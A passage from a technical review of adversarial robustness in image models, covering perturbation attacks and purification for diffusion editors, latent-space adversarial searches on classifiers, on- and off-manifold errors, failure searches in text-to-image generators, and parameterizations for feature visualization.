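$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_2^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_2^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

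With a single feature, the FID reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If one set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. A higher FID means that the edited pictures, as a group, look less like real ones. The table gives the results at a budget of 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255.

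| Model | Denoiser works on | FID, original pictures | FID, perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 178 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 179 |
| DiT-XL/2 | latents | 131 | 186 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 82 |

Only the change within each row is meaningful, because FID depends on the reference set and its size. Xue and Chen used ImageNet photographs for DiT and Guided Diffusion, and a collection of 400 artworks, cartoons, portraits and landscapes for the others. The fairest comparison is between DiT and Guided Diffusion, since both were trained on ImageNet. DiT's FID rose by 55 points and Guided Diffusion's by 1. But the two models differ in more than the encoder, since DiT is a transformer and Guided Diffusion is a U-Net, a convolutional network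 that shrinks its input and then expands it again.

FID also misses some of the change. At a budget of 16/255, Guided Diffusion still had an FID of 110, but the structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) between its edits and the original pictures fell from 0.66 to 0.57.

Xue and Chen explain the gap by pointing out that training makes a denoiser robust to Gaussian noise. A rough calculation shows why this might protect a pixel-space model. Diffusion models usually scale pixels to run from −1 to 1, where a perturbation budget of 8/255 is a change of 0.063. At the noise level where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the perturbation shrinks to 0.044, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, sixteen times as large. If an encoder first enlarged the perturbation tenfold, the perturbation would be more than half the size of the noise.

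They used this robustness to remove protective perturbations, which is called purification. A purifier adds a little noise to a protected picture and then denoises it with a diffusion model. Protecting pictures with AdvDM had raised the FID of their edits from 166 to 297. Purification with a latent diffusion model left the FID at 300, whereas purification with a pixel-space model lowered it to 161. Protection that relies on the encoder's weakness therefore fails against someone who first runs the picture through a model without an encoder.

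### Robust models or weak attacks

The attacks on pixel-space models may have failed because the models are robust or because the attacks were poor. Xue and Chen also tried a compute-intensive attack that calculates gradients through the whole editing process, and it failed too. However, most of their evidence concerns the training loss.

In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024) change the loss to a distance between features in the middle block of the U-Net. They add noise to the original and perturbed pictures, run both through the U-Net, and maximize this distance, measured with the same formula as FID. They also replace the per-pixel limit with a perceptual budget, which restricts how much the picture's features in an image classifier may change. In one version, they optimize the latent of an unrelated autoencoder, which decodes it into a picture.

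The tests covered three pixel-space models, which generate churches, cats and faces, with 30 pictures for each. A breakdown for the church model helps separate the effects of the three changes. "Edit similarity" compares the CLIP features of the edited original and the edited perturbed picture, so a lower value means a stronger attack. "Input similarity" is the SSIM between the two pictures before editing.

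| Loss | Search variable | Perceptual budget | Edit similarity | Input similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training loss | pixels | no | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| training loss | latent | no | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| training loss | latent | yes | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| feature loss | pixels | yes | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| feature loss | latent | yes | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The change of loss accounted for most of the attack's improvement. Switching from the training loss to the feature loss lowered the edit similarity from 0.96 to 0.81, with a latent as the search variable and the perceptual budget in place. Switching from pixels to a latent made the perturbation less visible but did not strengthen the attack much, if at all. The attack in the first row altered the input pictures the most and still had little effect on the edits. At least some of the earlier failures were therefore due to the attack itself.

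Yang and colleagues found a possible reason the training loss worked poorly. Maximizing it on a pixel-space model barely affected the early and middle blocks of the U-Net. Differences grew in the later blocks and then shrank before the output, possibly because direct connections from the early layers weakened them. Shih and colleagues targeted the middle block, which the training loss had barely affected.

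Pixel-space models still look harder to attack than latent diffusion models. With the feature loss and a search over pixels, the attack lowered edit similarity to 0.76, 0.81 and 0.62 on three pixel-space models (churches, cats and faces), but to 0.47, 0.52 and 0.44 for the same kinds of picture on a latent diffusion model. The editing settings may have differed, so the size of this gap is uncertain. On DeepFloyd IF, a pixel-space model trained on 1.2 billion captioned pictures, the version that searches over a latent lowered the similarity only to 0.86. An older method lowered it to 0.79 but visibly spoiled the input pictures. Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel-space models resist pixel-level attacks but not perceptual ones. Since they removed the strict limit on each pixel, their result does not refute what Xue and Chen measured under that limit.

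Yang and colleagues kept the strict limit and attacked a pixel-space purifier. They added one term to the training loss that strengthens fine detail in the purifier's output and another that makes its noise predictions at different noise levels more alike. They perturbed photographs of faces, purified them, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results with DreamBooth, and measured the FID of the pictures it generated. On one dataset their method reached 81, compared with 67 to 79 for four older methods. On the other it reached 91, compared with 75 to 90. These gains are modest and come mostly from fine detail. Yang and colleagues consider it infeasible to distort a picture's overall structure this way, because the purifier adds too little noise for its denoiser to rebuild that structure.

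A poorly matched loss can also make other editing methods look robust. *DIA The Adversarial Exposure of Deterministic Inversion in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies editors that first run the denoising process backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate a photograph. AdvDM and PhotoGuard disrupt these editors only weakly. The paper attributes this to losses that do not match the many-step path from photograph to edit, and finds that an attack on the whole path is effective.

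### Assigning a failure to a component

One experiment on latent diffusion seems to contradict the case against the encoder, suggesting instead that the denoiser is the weak part. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* perturbed pixels to disturb one module at a time and used SSIM to compare the edits of the original and perturbed images. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, targeting the encoder gave an SSIM of 0.23, while targeting a set of convolutional layers in the denoiser gave 0.08, which means far more damage.

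However, random noise added to the picture gave 0.20, so the search aimed at the encoder did no better than chance. Other searches corrupt latents easily, so this one was probably weak. The edits were also much stronger than those Xue and colleagues illustrate (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.2 and 0.3), so the denoiser had to generate more of the picture. The ranking also varies between models. In InstructPix2Pix, another latent diffusion editor, aiming at the encoder lowered the SSIM more than aiming at the denoiser did (to 0.13, against 0.15).

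A deeper problem, which a better search would not solve, is that a pixel search can favor directions the encoder enlarges over those the denoiser enlarges. Suppose a latent can change in two directions, $a$ and $b$. The encoder enlarges pixel changes tenfold along $a$ and leaves them unchanged along $b$. The denoiser leaves changes along $a$ unchanged and enlarges those along $b$ fivefold. A unit change in the pixels can then move the output by 10 along $a$ or by 5 along $b$, so a pixel search chooses $a$.

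A researcher who measures the objective at the denoiser sees a change of 10 and may attribute it to the denoiser, which only passed it on. A researcher who also inspects the latent will correctly attribute this failure to the encoder, but may wrongly conclude that the denoiser is robust. If the developer fixed the encoder so that it no longer enlarged changes along $a$, the next pixel search would find $b$. A direct search over the latent would have found $b$ immediately.

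Pixel search correctly shows that an uploaded picture can move the whole editor's output by 10, but it doesn't show how much each component contributed. A better test would give the denoiser the latent of a perturbed picture, and then the original latent plus a random change of the same size. If both did similar damage, the size of the change, which the encoder produced, would explain the failure. If the perturbed picture's latent did much more damage, the denoiser would be sensitive to the direction of that change.

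The same caution applies to *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026), which studies how to undo protective perturbations. It uses one loss to restore the match between an image and its latent, and another to lower the denoiser's training loss, which the protection had raised. The raised loss does not prove that the denoiser is defective, because a sound denoiser may also predict noise badly in a corrupted latent.

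Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion and other models of its generation. Newer editors such as FLUX use flow models, which learn a path from noise to image somewhat differently. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (August 2026) lists many protections for diffusion models and describes one for FLUX-style editing, Flux-Guard, as an early example. It is much less clear whether the encoder is also the weak part of these newer editors.

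## Searching over latents and decoding them into images

An autoencoder can also help researchers study a model that doesn't include one. To look for mistakes in an ordinary image classifier, a researcher encodes a photograph once, then repeatedly decodes the latent, runs the classifier on the resulting image, and updates the latent to raise the classifier's loss. At each step, the gradient passes back through the classifier and the decoder to the latent. Feature visualization can use the same setup.

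If the decoded image still matches its label, any mistake the model makes on it is real. But the search can find only images that the decoder can produce.

### Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latents of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pictures that fool one classifier, the source, whose weights the attacker has. It then tests whether the same pictures fool other classifiers, a property called transfer. The search minimizes

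$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell\big(f(t(D(z))),\,y\big)\right]+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big)$$

where $z$ is the latent, $D$ the decoder, $f$ the source classifier, $\ell$ its loss and $y$ the correct label. The first term rewards mistakes. The second is a penalty on any of the $n$ pixel values that moves more than $\epsilon$ from the original picture $x$. In the main experiments $\epsilon$ is 16 levels on the colour scale from 0 to 255.

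Here $t$ is a random transformation. At each step the attack decodes the latent and makes four copies of the image, each randomly resized and then cropped near the centre. It averages the classifier's loss over the copies, a technique called expectation over transformations. The decoder outputs 256 × 256 pixel images, but many classifiers take 224 × 224, so a change that worked only at one exact size and alignment would be little use.

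The optimizer then updates the latent $z$. After every tenth step, the attack slightly blurs the total change so far, $\Delta z = z - z_0$, and adds it back to the original latent $z_0$. This keeps small blotches from building up during the search.

Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the altered images on nine classifiers, including the source. For each source, the table compares their attack with the most successful of six pixel attacks. They reported the visible change as a signal-to-noise ratio, converted here to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value.

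| Source | Success, latent attack | Success, best pixel attack | Typical change, latent attack | Typical change, best pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 20 levels | 11 levels |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 20 levels | 12 levels |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 29 levels | 15 levels |

With ResNet-50 as the source, the latent attack's whole advantage came from transformers, whose design differs most from the source's. It succeeded 86.5 percent of the time on the four transformers, compared with 72.8 percent for the best pixel attack, but the pixel attack P2FA did better on each of the four other convolutional networks. The latent attack was also harder to undo, succeeding 64 percent of the time after a diffusion model purified the images, while no pixel attack exceeded 30 percent.

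However, the latent attack made much larger changes. The typical change exceeded the limit of 16 levels per pixel value, so many of these pictures must have broken it. The penalty is too weak to prevent this. With the weight $\lambda = 10$ that Shaar and colleagues used, exceeding the limit by 10 levels at every pixel worsens the objective by about 0.4, while lowering the classifier's probability for the correct label from 90 to 1 percent improves it by 4.5. Varying $\epsilon$ from 4 to 32 levels left the success rate between 89.5 and 89.9 percent, which suggests that the nominal limit hardly constrained the search.

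Larger changes were not necessarily easier to see. Shaar and colleagues showed eight people single pictures and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 19 percent of the latent attack's pictures to be original, about the same as for the pixel attack GI-FGSM, compared with 12 percent for P2FA and 92 percent for untouched photographs. DiffAttack, which also uses a diffusion model, reached 57 percent but transferred far less well, with an average success rate of 51 percent. The latent attack may therefore offer a good trade-off between transfer and visibility, but people still recognized most of its pictures as modified.

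### Why the changes are smooth, and what they miss

Each position in the latent grid mainly affects a patch of about 8 × 8 pixels, and the decoder has learned to produce natural-looking pictures, so small changes to the latent tend to alter shading, colour or shape across a whole patch. Shaar and colleagues confirmed this by using a Fourier transform to split the changes in 100 pictures into coarse and fine patterns. The latent attack put a larger share of its change into coarse patterns than any other attack they tested.

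Coarse patterns survive resizing because shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels. If a search changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels, averaging them in pairs cancels the changes. If it raises all four by 8, both averages rise by 8. Purifiers also remove fine noise more easily than a gradual shift in shading.

Smoothness may not be the main reason for the transfer, though. Without the averaging, blurring and penalty, the search still succeeded 96.8 percent of the time. Adding only the averaging raised the success rate to 98.1 percent, while adding only the blur, which makes changes smoother, lowered it to 82.0 percent. But the blur also reduced the typical change from 26 levels to 18, so a fair test of smoothness would compare smooth and fine-grained changes of equal size.

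Latent searches provide little information about the worst case under a pixel budget. For a 256 × 256 picture, Stable Diffusion's latent has 4,096 numbers. Near any starting point, a latent search can therefore move the picture in at most 4,096 independent directions, compared with 196,608 for a pixel search. The most damaging change of 8 levels per pixel may well be a fine alternating pattern that the decoder cannot produce. So a pixel search may still succeed easily when a latent search finds nothing.

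### Errors on and off the data manifold

Natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often imagine them as a thin, curved surface in that space, called the data manifold. A handwritten 8 can lean or thicken and stay on the surface, but adding static to its background takes it off. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used this idea to distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. An off-manifold example is a picture that the process behind the data would never produce. An on-manifold example $\tilde{x}$ is one that it could produce, and for which

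$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

Here $f(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's prediction and $p$ is the true probability of a label given the picture. The second condition excludes cases where the search has turned an 8 into a 3.

Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Stutz and colleagues created a dataset with a known one. Their program, which served as a perfect decoder, drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated them. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a search starting from a 5 would probably end with a 5.

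Pixel searches left the manifold almost at a right angle. For the synthetic letters, the point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original picture. Latent searches also found mistakes, though with more difficulty, and they changed the pictures in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. More data lowered both the error on ordinary test pictures and the success rate of latent searches, but barely changed the success rate of pixel searches. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold errors are generalization errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new natural pictures. A latent search deliberately looks for such mistakes, which a test set contains only by chance. The link between the two kinds of error was weaker for clothing,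 where the learned decoders were less accurate, and most of the on-manifold faces looked unrealistic.

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues removed the decoder's inaccuracy from the comparison. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on ImageNet photographs and replaced each photograph with the closest picture it could generate. All training and test pictures lay exactly on the generator's manifold, so nothing was lost in decoding. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained in four ways.

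| Training | No attack | Pixel search | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| against pixel searches | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| against latent searches | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| against both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training a classifier against one kind of search, latent or pixel, gave it little protection against the other. A developer who tests only with latent searches could therefore approve a classifier that a pixel search defeats almost every time, and testing only with pixel searches is nearly as serious a mistake.

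Staying near the manifold can sometimes fool a classifier more easily than leaving it. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) searched along selected directions in pixel space under one fixed budget. Changes along the 500 directions in which small training photographs vary most cut a classifier's accuracy from 92 to 12 percent, compared with 22 percent for the 500 directions in which they vary least. However, a flat set of 500 directions only crudely approximates a curved manifold.

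Theory helps explain why off-manifold errors persist in accurate classifiers. If the training images never vary in some direction, training does little to correct the network's response to changes in that direction. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved for a simple type of two-layer network that a larger gap between the dimensions of the data and the input makes off-manifold attacks easier. The gap does not affect accuracy on natural data.

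In real networks the gap seems to be enormous. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and used gradient ascent to produce many pictures that a network confidently assigned to one class. They then estimated the number of directions in which these pictures vary:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

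Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one principal direction. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. For a standard ResNet-50, $d$ exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures of one class. The starting noise varies in every direction, which probably raises the ResNet-50 figure. Still, the network confidently classifies all of these pictures as members of the class, so the inputs it assigns to a class include a vast range that look nothing like natural pictures. A latent search with a good decoder leaves most of that range unexplored.

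### Searching an image generator for its own failures

Researchers can also use this search to study an image generator, with a classifier evaluating the images. SAGE, introduced in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski et al., 2023), did this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other models of its time. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it is one of the few studies that compared several search spaces on the same generators.

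In SAGE's latent search, the search variable is the random noise from which generation starts. With the prompt fixed, for example as "A photo of a cat", the search alters the noise slightly to lower the judge's confidence that the picture contains a cat. The gradient fades on its way back through hundreds of denoising steps, so SAGE adds a temporary shortcut from the starting noise to a later step and removes it before drawing the final picture. In the prompt search, a language model proposes possible next words and the gradient guides the choice, which keeps the prompt readable. A third search optimizes a single token embedding. Each space exposed different failures:

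| Search space | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Prompts | missing or merged objects; errors with actions, numbers, parts and viewpoints |
| Starting noise | distorted pictures; natural-looking backgrounds without the requested object |
| One token embedding | a picture of a different object, whatever the rest of the prompt requests |

For example, Stable Diffusion usually drew "a cat and fish" well, but when Liu and colleagues replaced "and" with "fighting", 97 percent of the pictures contained no cat. Such a failure matters to any user who types those words. How much a failure found by searching over the noise matters depends on how often random sampling produces similar noise.

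Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the optimized noise still looked like a normal random sample. About 13 percent of SAGE's successful results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed the test, compared with 75 percent for ordinary projected gradient descent. But the test measures only the overall distribution of the numbers, so it can miss an unusual spatial arrangement. Random sampling without any search provides better evidence. For five object categories that SAGE had identified as fragile, 9 percent of random pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 51 percent from GLIDE, an older model, did not show the requested object.

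The judge can also be wrong. With ordinary projected gradient descent, the automatic judge counted 64 percent of the searches as successful, but people confirmed only 12.5 percent. In most of the other cases, the generator had drawn the object correctly and the judge had misclassified it. SAGE reached 81 percent by human judgement, partly because it used several classifiers, including one trained only on outlines. In a smaller test, adding this outline classifier raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5 to 77.5 percent.

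More recent work usually concentrates on one of these spaces. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches over prompts. It combined 758 kinds of object with up to two attributes each and generated 25 pictures per combination. A combination counted as a failure if a vision-language model recognized the intended content in fewer than 80 percent of its pictures. The search found about 247,000 failing combinations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 440,000 in the newer SDXL Turbo, but it tried far more combinations on SDXL Turbo, so the higher count doesn't necessarily make that model worse. On the 758 single-object tests, which were the same for both models, Stable Diffusion failed 21 percent and SDXL Turbo 12 percent. *FineGRAIN* (2025) has people label every picture instead of relying on an automatic judge. It tests five models, including Flux, on 27 kinds of failure, but uses handwritten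 prompts instead of a search.

In newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.0, the same prompt can still give good or poor pictures depending only on the starting noise, as *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied models that developers had altered to "unlearn" a concept. When they took prompts that had seemed safe with one starting noise and changed only the noise, the concept returned in up to 55 percent of the pictures. They sampled the noise at random, without an optimizer, so normal use could cause the same failures. A safety test that uses one starting noise per prompt can easily miss them.

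### Checking the result of a latent search

A decoder can cause classification mistakes before any search begins. When Shaar and colleagues encoded and decoded their photographs without searching, the attack's measured success rate was already 10.2 percent. The typical pixel change was about 13 levels, more than P2FA made in its entire attack from ResNet-50. Any report of a latent search should include this encode-decode baseline, because it would account for most of a 15 percent success rate, though little of a 90 percent one. A stricter method is to check each picture separately. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) decoded each starting latent first and discarded it if the classifier already got the picture wrong.

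Neither check catches artefacts that appear only as the latent moves away from its starting point. A researcher can test for these by decoding random latent changes of the same size as the optimized ones, or by repeating the search with a second decoder. If the classifier makes the same kind of mistake with both decoders, an artefact of the first probably didn't cause it. Passing the final image through a second autoencoder is quicker, but the result is harder to interpret because that autoencoder may also erase a real detail that caused the mistake.

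The decoder can strongly affect how many failures a search finds. Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with three types of generator. For handwritten digits, a simple variational autoencoder was good enough. For more complex photographs, diffusion models produced up to 80 percent more images that fooled the classifier but were still recognizable to people as the intended class. The number of failures found with one decoder therefore partly reflects that decoder's quality.

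Only people can reliably judge whether an image still matches its original label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to assess pictures from five test generators, some of which searched over latents. Automatic validity checks, which test whether a picture belongs to the classifier's task at all, accepted 84 percent of the pictures and agreed with people 78 percent of the time. But a valid picture can have the wrong label. If a search turns a 9 into a clear 4, a classifier that answers "4" is right, even though the original label was 9. Participants in the user study of Latent Transfer Attack judged whether pictures looked modified, not what they showed, so the study does not establish whether the labels were still correct.

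These checks can remove false failures but can't reveal failures that the decoder prevents the search from finding. Shaar and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may miss effective changes that need fine pixel detail. One way to estimate how many failures the search misses is to take adversarial examples from a pixel search, encode and decode them, and count how many still fool the classifier. If most no longer fool it, a latent search with that autoencoder would probably have missed them.

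## Choosing the parameterization for image feature visualization

The basic method of feature visualization, activation maximization, starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent to raise the activation $a(x)$ of one unit, either a single neuron or a whole channel. A search over pixels can reach every image, including those that a decoder would rule out, and it usually ends in fine, colourful noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Every remedy assumes something about what images look like. Stronger assumptions give more readable pictures but make it harder to tell whether a picture reflects the network or the assumption.

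### Where the noise comes from

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. For example, if a filter covers three pixels and moves two at a time along a row, its windows overlap at every second pixel. Those pixels affect two outputs, while the pixels between them affect only one. If the filter's weights are all equal, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2, and every step of gradient ascent adds more of this pattern.

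Some of the noise may also reflect what the network uses. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that local textures and other fine detail that people may not recognize can help networks classify well. Removing the noise could therefore remove some of the features the network relies on.

The mildest remedy is to transform the picture randomly before each step. In the example, a shift of one pixel turns 1, 2, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 2, 1, so over many random shifts the pattern averages to 1.5 everywhere. Olah and colleagues shifted their pictures by up to 16 pixels, resized them by up to 5 percent, and rotated them by up to 5 degrees. This method assumes only that a unit should still respond after such small changes.

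Blurring the image after each step makes a stronger assumption, that images contain little fine detail. It suppresses noise but also edges, which many units respond to. Blurring the gradient is gentler, because fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently points toward it.

### Fourier coefficients

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes. Olah and colleagues optimized the coefficients of these waves instead of the pixels. If $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, the parameterization is

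$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z),\qquad w_f\propto \frac1f$$

Here $z$ holds the coefficients that the optimizer changes, $f$ is a wave's frequency, and $\odot$ multiplies each coefficient by its own scale $w_f$. In natural photographs, the typical strength of a wave falls roughly as $1/f$. Dividing each wave's coefficient by that strength gives the coefficients in $z$ about the same typical size. The $f=0$ coefficient, which sets the average brightness, needs a separate finite scale.

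Because of the factor $GG^{\top}$ derived earlier, the scaling changes the path of the search. Plain gradient ascent multiplies the gradient's component at frequency $f$ by $w_f^2$, so for the same pixel gradient, a wave with one cycle across the picture grows 2,500 times as fast as one with 50 cycles. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that gives every coefficient a step of similar size, which reduces the ratio to about 50. The search still fills in broad shapes before fine detail.

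The parameterization can still produce every image, including the noisy ones from a pixel search. No scale is zero, so any picture $x$ has coefficients $z=\mathcal{F}(x)/w$ that produce it. A perfect optimizer with unlimited time would find the same best picture in either space, but real optimizers stop early and settle in local optima. Olah and colleagues could not tell which of these two limits explains the cleaner results. Their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that slow progress plays a part. But the scaling also seemed to reduce fine noise when they switched off every other remedy, so it may lead the search to different optima.

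Colours need a similar treatment, because red, green and blue values are correlated in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured the colours' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition to factor it as $\Sigma=LL^{\top}$. The optimizer changes uncorrelated values $u$, and the pixel's colour is $Lu$. With two colours of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a gradient of $(1,1)$ moves the colours by $(1.9,1.9)$, while a gradient of $(1,-1)$ moves them by only $(0.1,-0.1)$. Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as hue, and garish colours appear only if the gradient keeps pointing towards them over many steps.

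These two changes of variables can determine whether an optimization works. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives an example from style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Most good results had come from the VGG family of networks. Optimizing scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, with the same objective, produced attractive results with a different network.

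Zhu and Cangelosi ran a Fourier search on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. By eye, they recognized spotted patterns for the ladybird unit and orange wings for the monarch butterfly unit in all four networks, though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse.

However, the formula they give has no frequency scaling. An unscaled Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so $GG^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it would over pixels. The clean pictures must be partly due to the random transformations they also applied, or to a detail the formula leaves out.

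### Fixing the magnitudes and searching over phase

Frequency scaling proved too weak for some large networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used the 2017 method to visualize the 1,000 class units of a vision transformer. On average, the pictures had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Adding more random transformations did not help.

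Their method, MACO, turns the preference for natural frequencies into a fixed rule. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, which sets the contrast of a wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which sets its position. MACO computes the average magnitude of every wave over a set of photographs and keeps it constant. The optimizer changes only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

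where $\tau$ is a random transformation, here a crop followed by resizing, plus added noise. The optimizer can slide waves until their crests line up into an edge, but it cannot make any wave stronger. Phase is a sensible choice of variable because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

Unlike frequency scaling, this rule excludes some images. MACO cannot produce a picture filled with fine stripes, because such a picture needs almost all its contrast at one frequency. If a unit responds most strongly to such stripes, the visualization will show something else. Strictly speaking, the rule also excludes nearly every real photograph, since each photograph's magnitudes differ from the average.

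Fel and colleagues compared three parameterizations on 500 ImageNet classes, with one picture for each class and network. In the table, FID measures the distance from real photographs, so lower is better. "Recognized" is the share of pictures that six other classifiers assigned to the intended class, on average.

| Network | FID, pixels | FID, Fourier | FID, phase only | Recognized, Fourier | Recognized, phase only |
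|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 247 | 250 | 231 | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | 269 | 258 | 242 | 40% | 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 346 | 318 | 313 | 38% | 91% |

The improvement in FID is small, and MACO has an advantage on this measure because it imposes natural magnitudes from the start. The recognition rates are more impressive, because six other networks should not recognize a pattern that only exploits one network's quirks. But agreement among classifiers does not establish that an image shows the cues the visualized network relies on, and a visualization that correctly showed a feature peculiar to that network would score worse.

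Another experiment measured how strongly the images activated the class units of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Without random transformations, the Fourier search reached an activation of 12.4 and the phase-only search 11.7, so fixing all the magnitudes reduced activation only slightly. With transformations, MACO reached only 5.1, but its images were closer to real ones (FID fell from 325 to 211). The images that activate the units most are clearly not the most natural ones, and the use of transformations largely determines which kind the search produces.

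### Letting a generator draw the picture

A stronger assumption is that the visualization should look like the output of an image generator. As in the previous section, the optimizer changes the generator's latent code, but here it raises a unit's activation instead of a classifier's loss. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this method to feature visualization in 2016. Lucent, an open-source library for feature visualization, offers a version of their generator alongside pixel and Fourier parameterizations, so a researcher can optimize the same objective with all three. The generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from features in a late layer of an older image classifier, and these features are its latent codes. Lucent's default is Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours.

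A prior can also enter as a second term in the objective. If a model of natural images supplies the gradient of $\log p(x)$, the optimizer can add it to the gradient of a classifier's confidence in class $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$$

because $p(y)$ does not depend on the picture. A diffusion model provides the first term at every noise level. Its noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ gives an estimate of the required gradient, $-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The search then alternates between removing noise and nudging the picture towards a higher activation, so each step pulls the picture back towards what the diffusion model considers likely.

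The equation also implies a weakness of the procedure, which is that with a good prior and an accurate classifier it produces realistic pictures of class $y$ whatever cues the classifier uses. If one classifier recognizes cats by shape and another by fur, but they give the same answers on natural pictures, the search returns much the same pictures of cats for both.

### What came from the generator?

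Supporters of strong priors can argue that a network ordinarily receives photographs, and the pattern that excites a unit most among all possible pixel values may never occur in them, so it is a poor guide to what the unit does in practice. A generator limits the search to pictures that could occur. People can also describe and compare its results. Sampling different starting codes can reveal several kinds of picture that excite the same unit, whereas a search from noise tends to return one extreme example. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose first visualization suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they rewarded a set of visualizations for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to fur texture.

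The case for weak priors is that a strong prior undermines the reason for optimizing. Photographs that excite a unit contain both the cause of its response and whatever usually accompanies that cause. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization can separate the two. A strong prior mixes them again because it has learned which things occur together. In the extreme case, searching a perfect model of photographs is much like searching a collection of photographs. Fel and colleagues reject learned priors because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the network's.

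A small calculation shows how large the confusion can be. Describe a picture by two numbers, the amount of sky and the presence of an aeroplane, and let the unit respond only to sky. Its gradient is $g=(1,0)$. Suppose that under the prior both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Maximizing the activation plus a Gaussian log-prior of weight $\lambda$ gives

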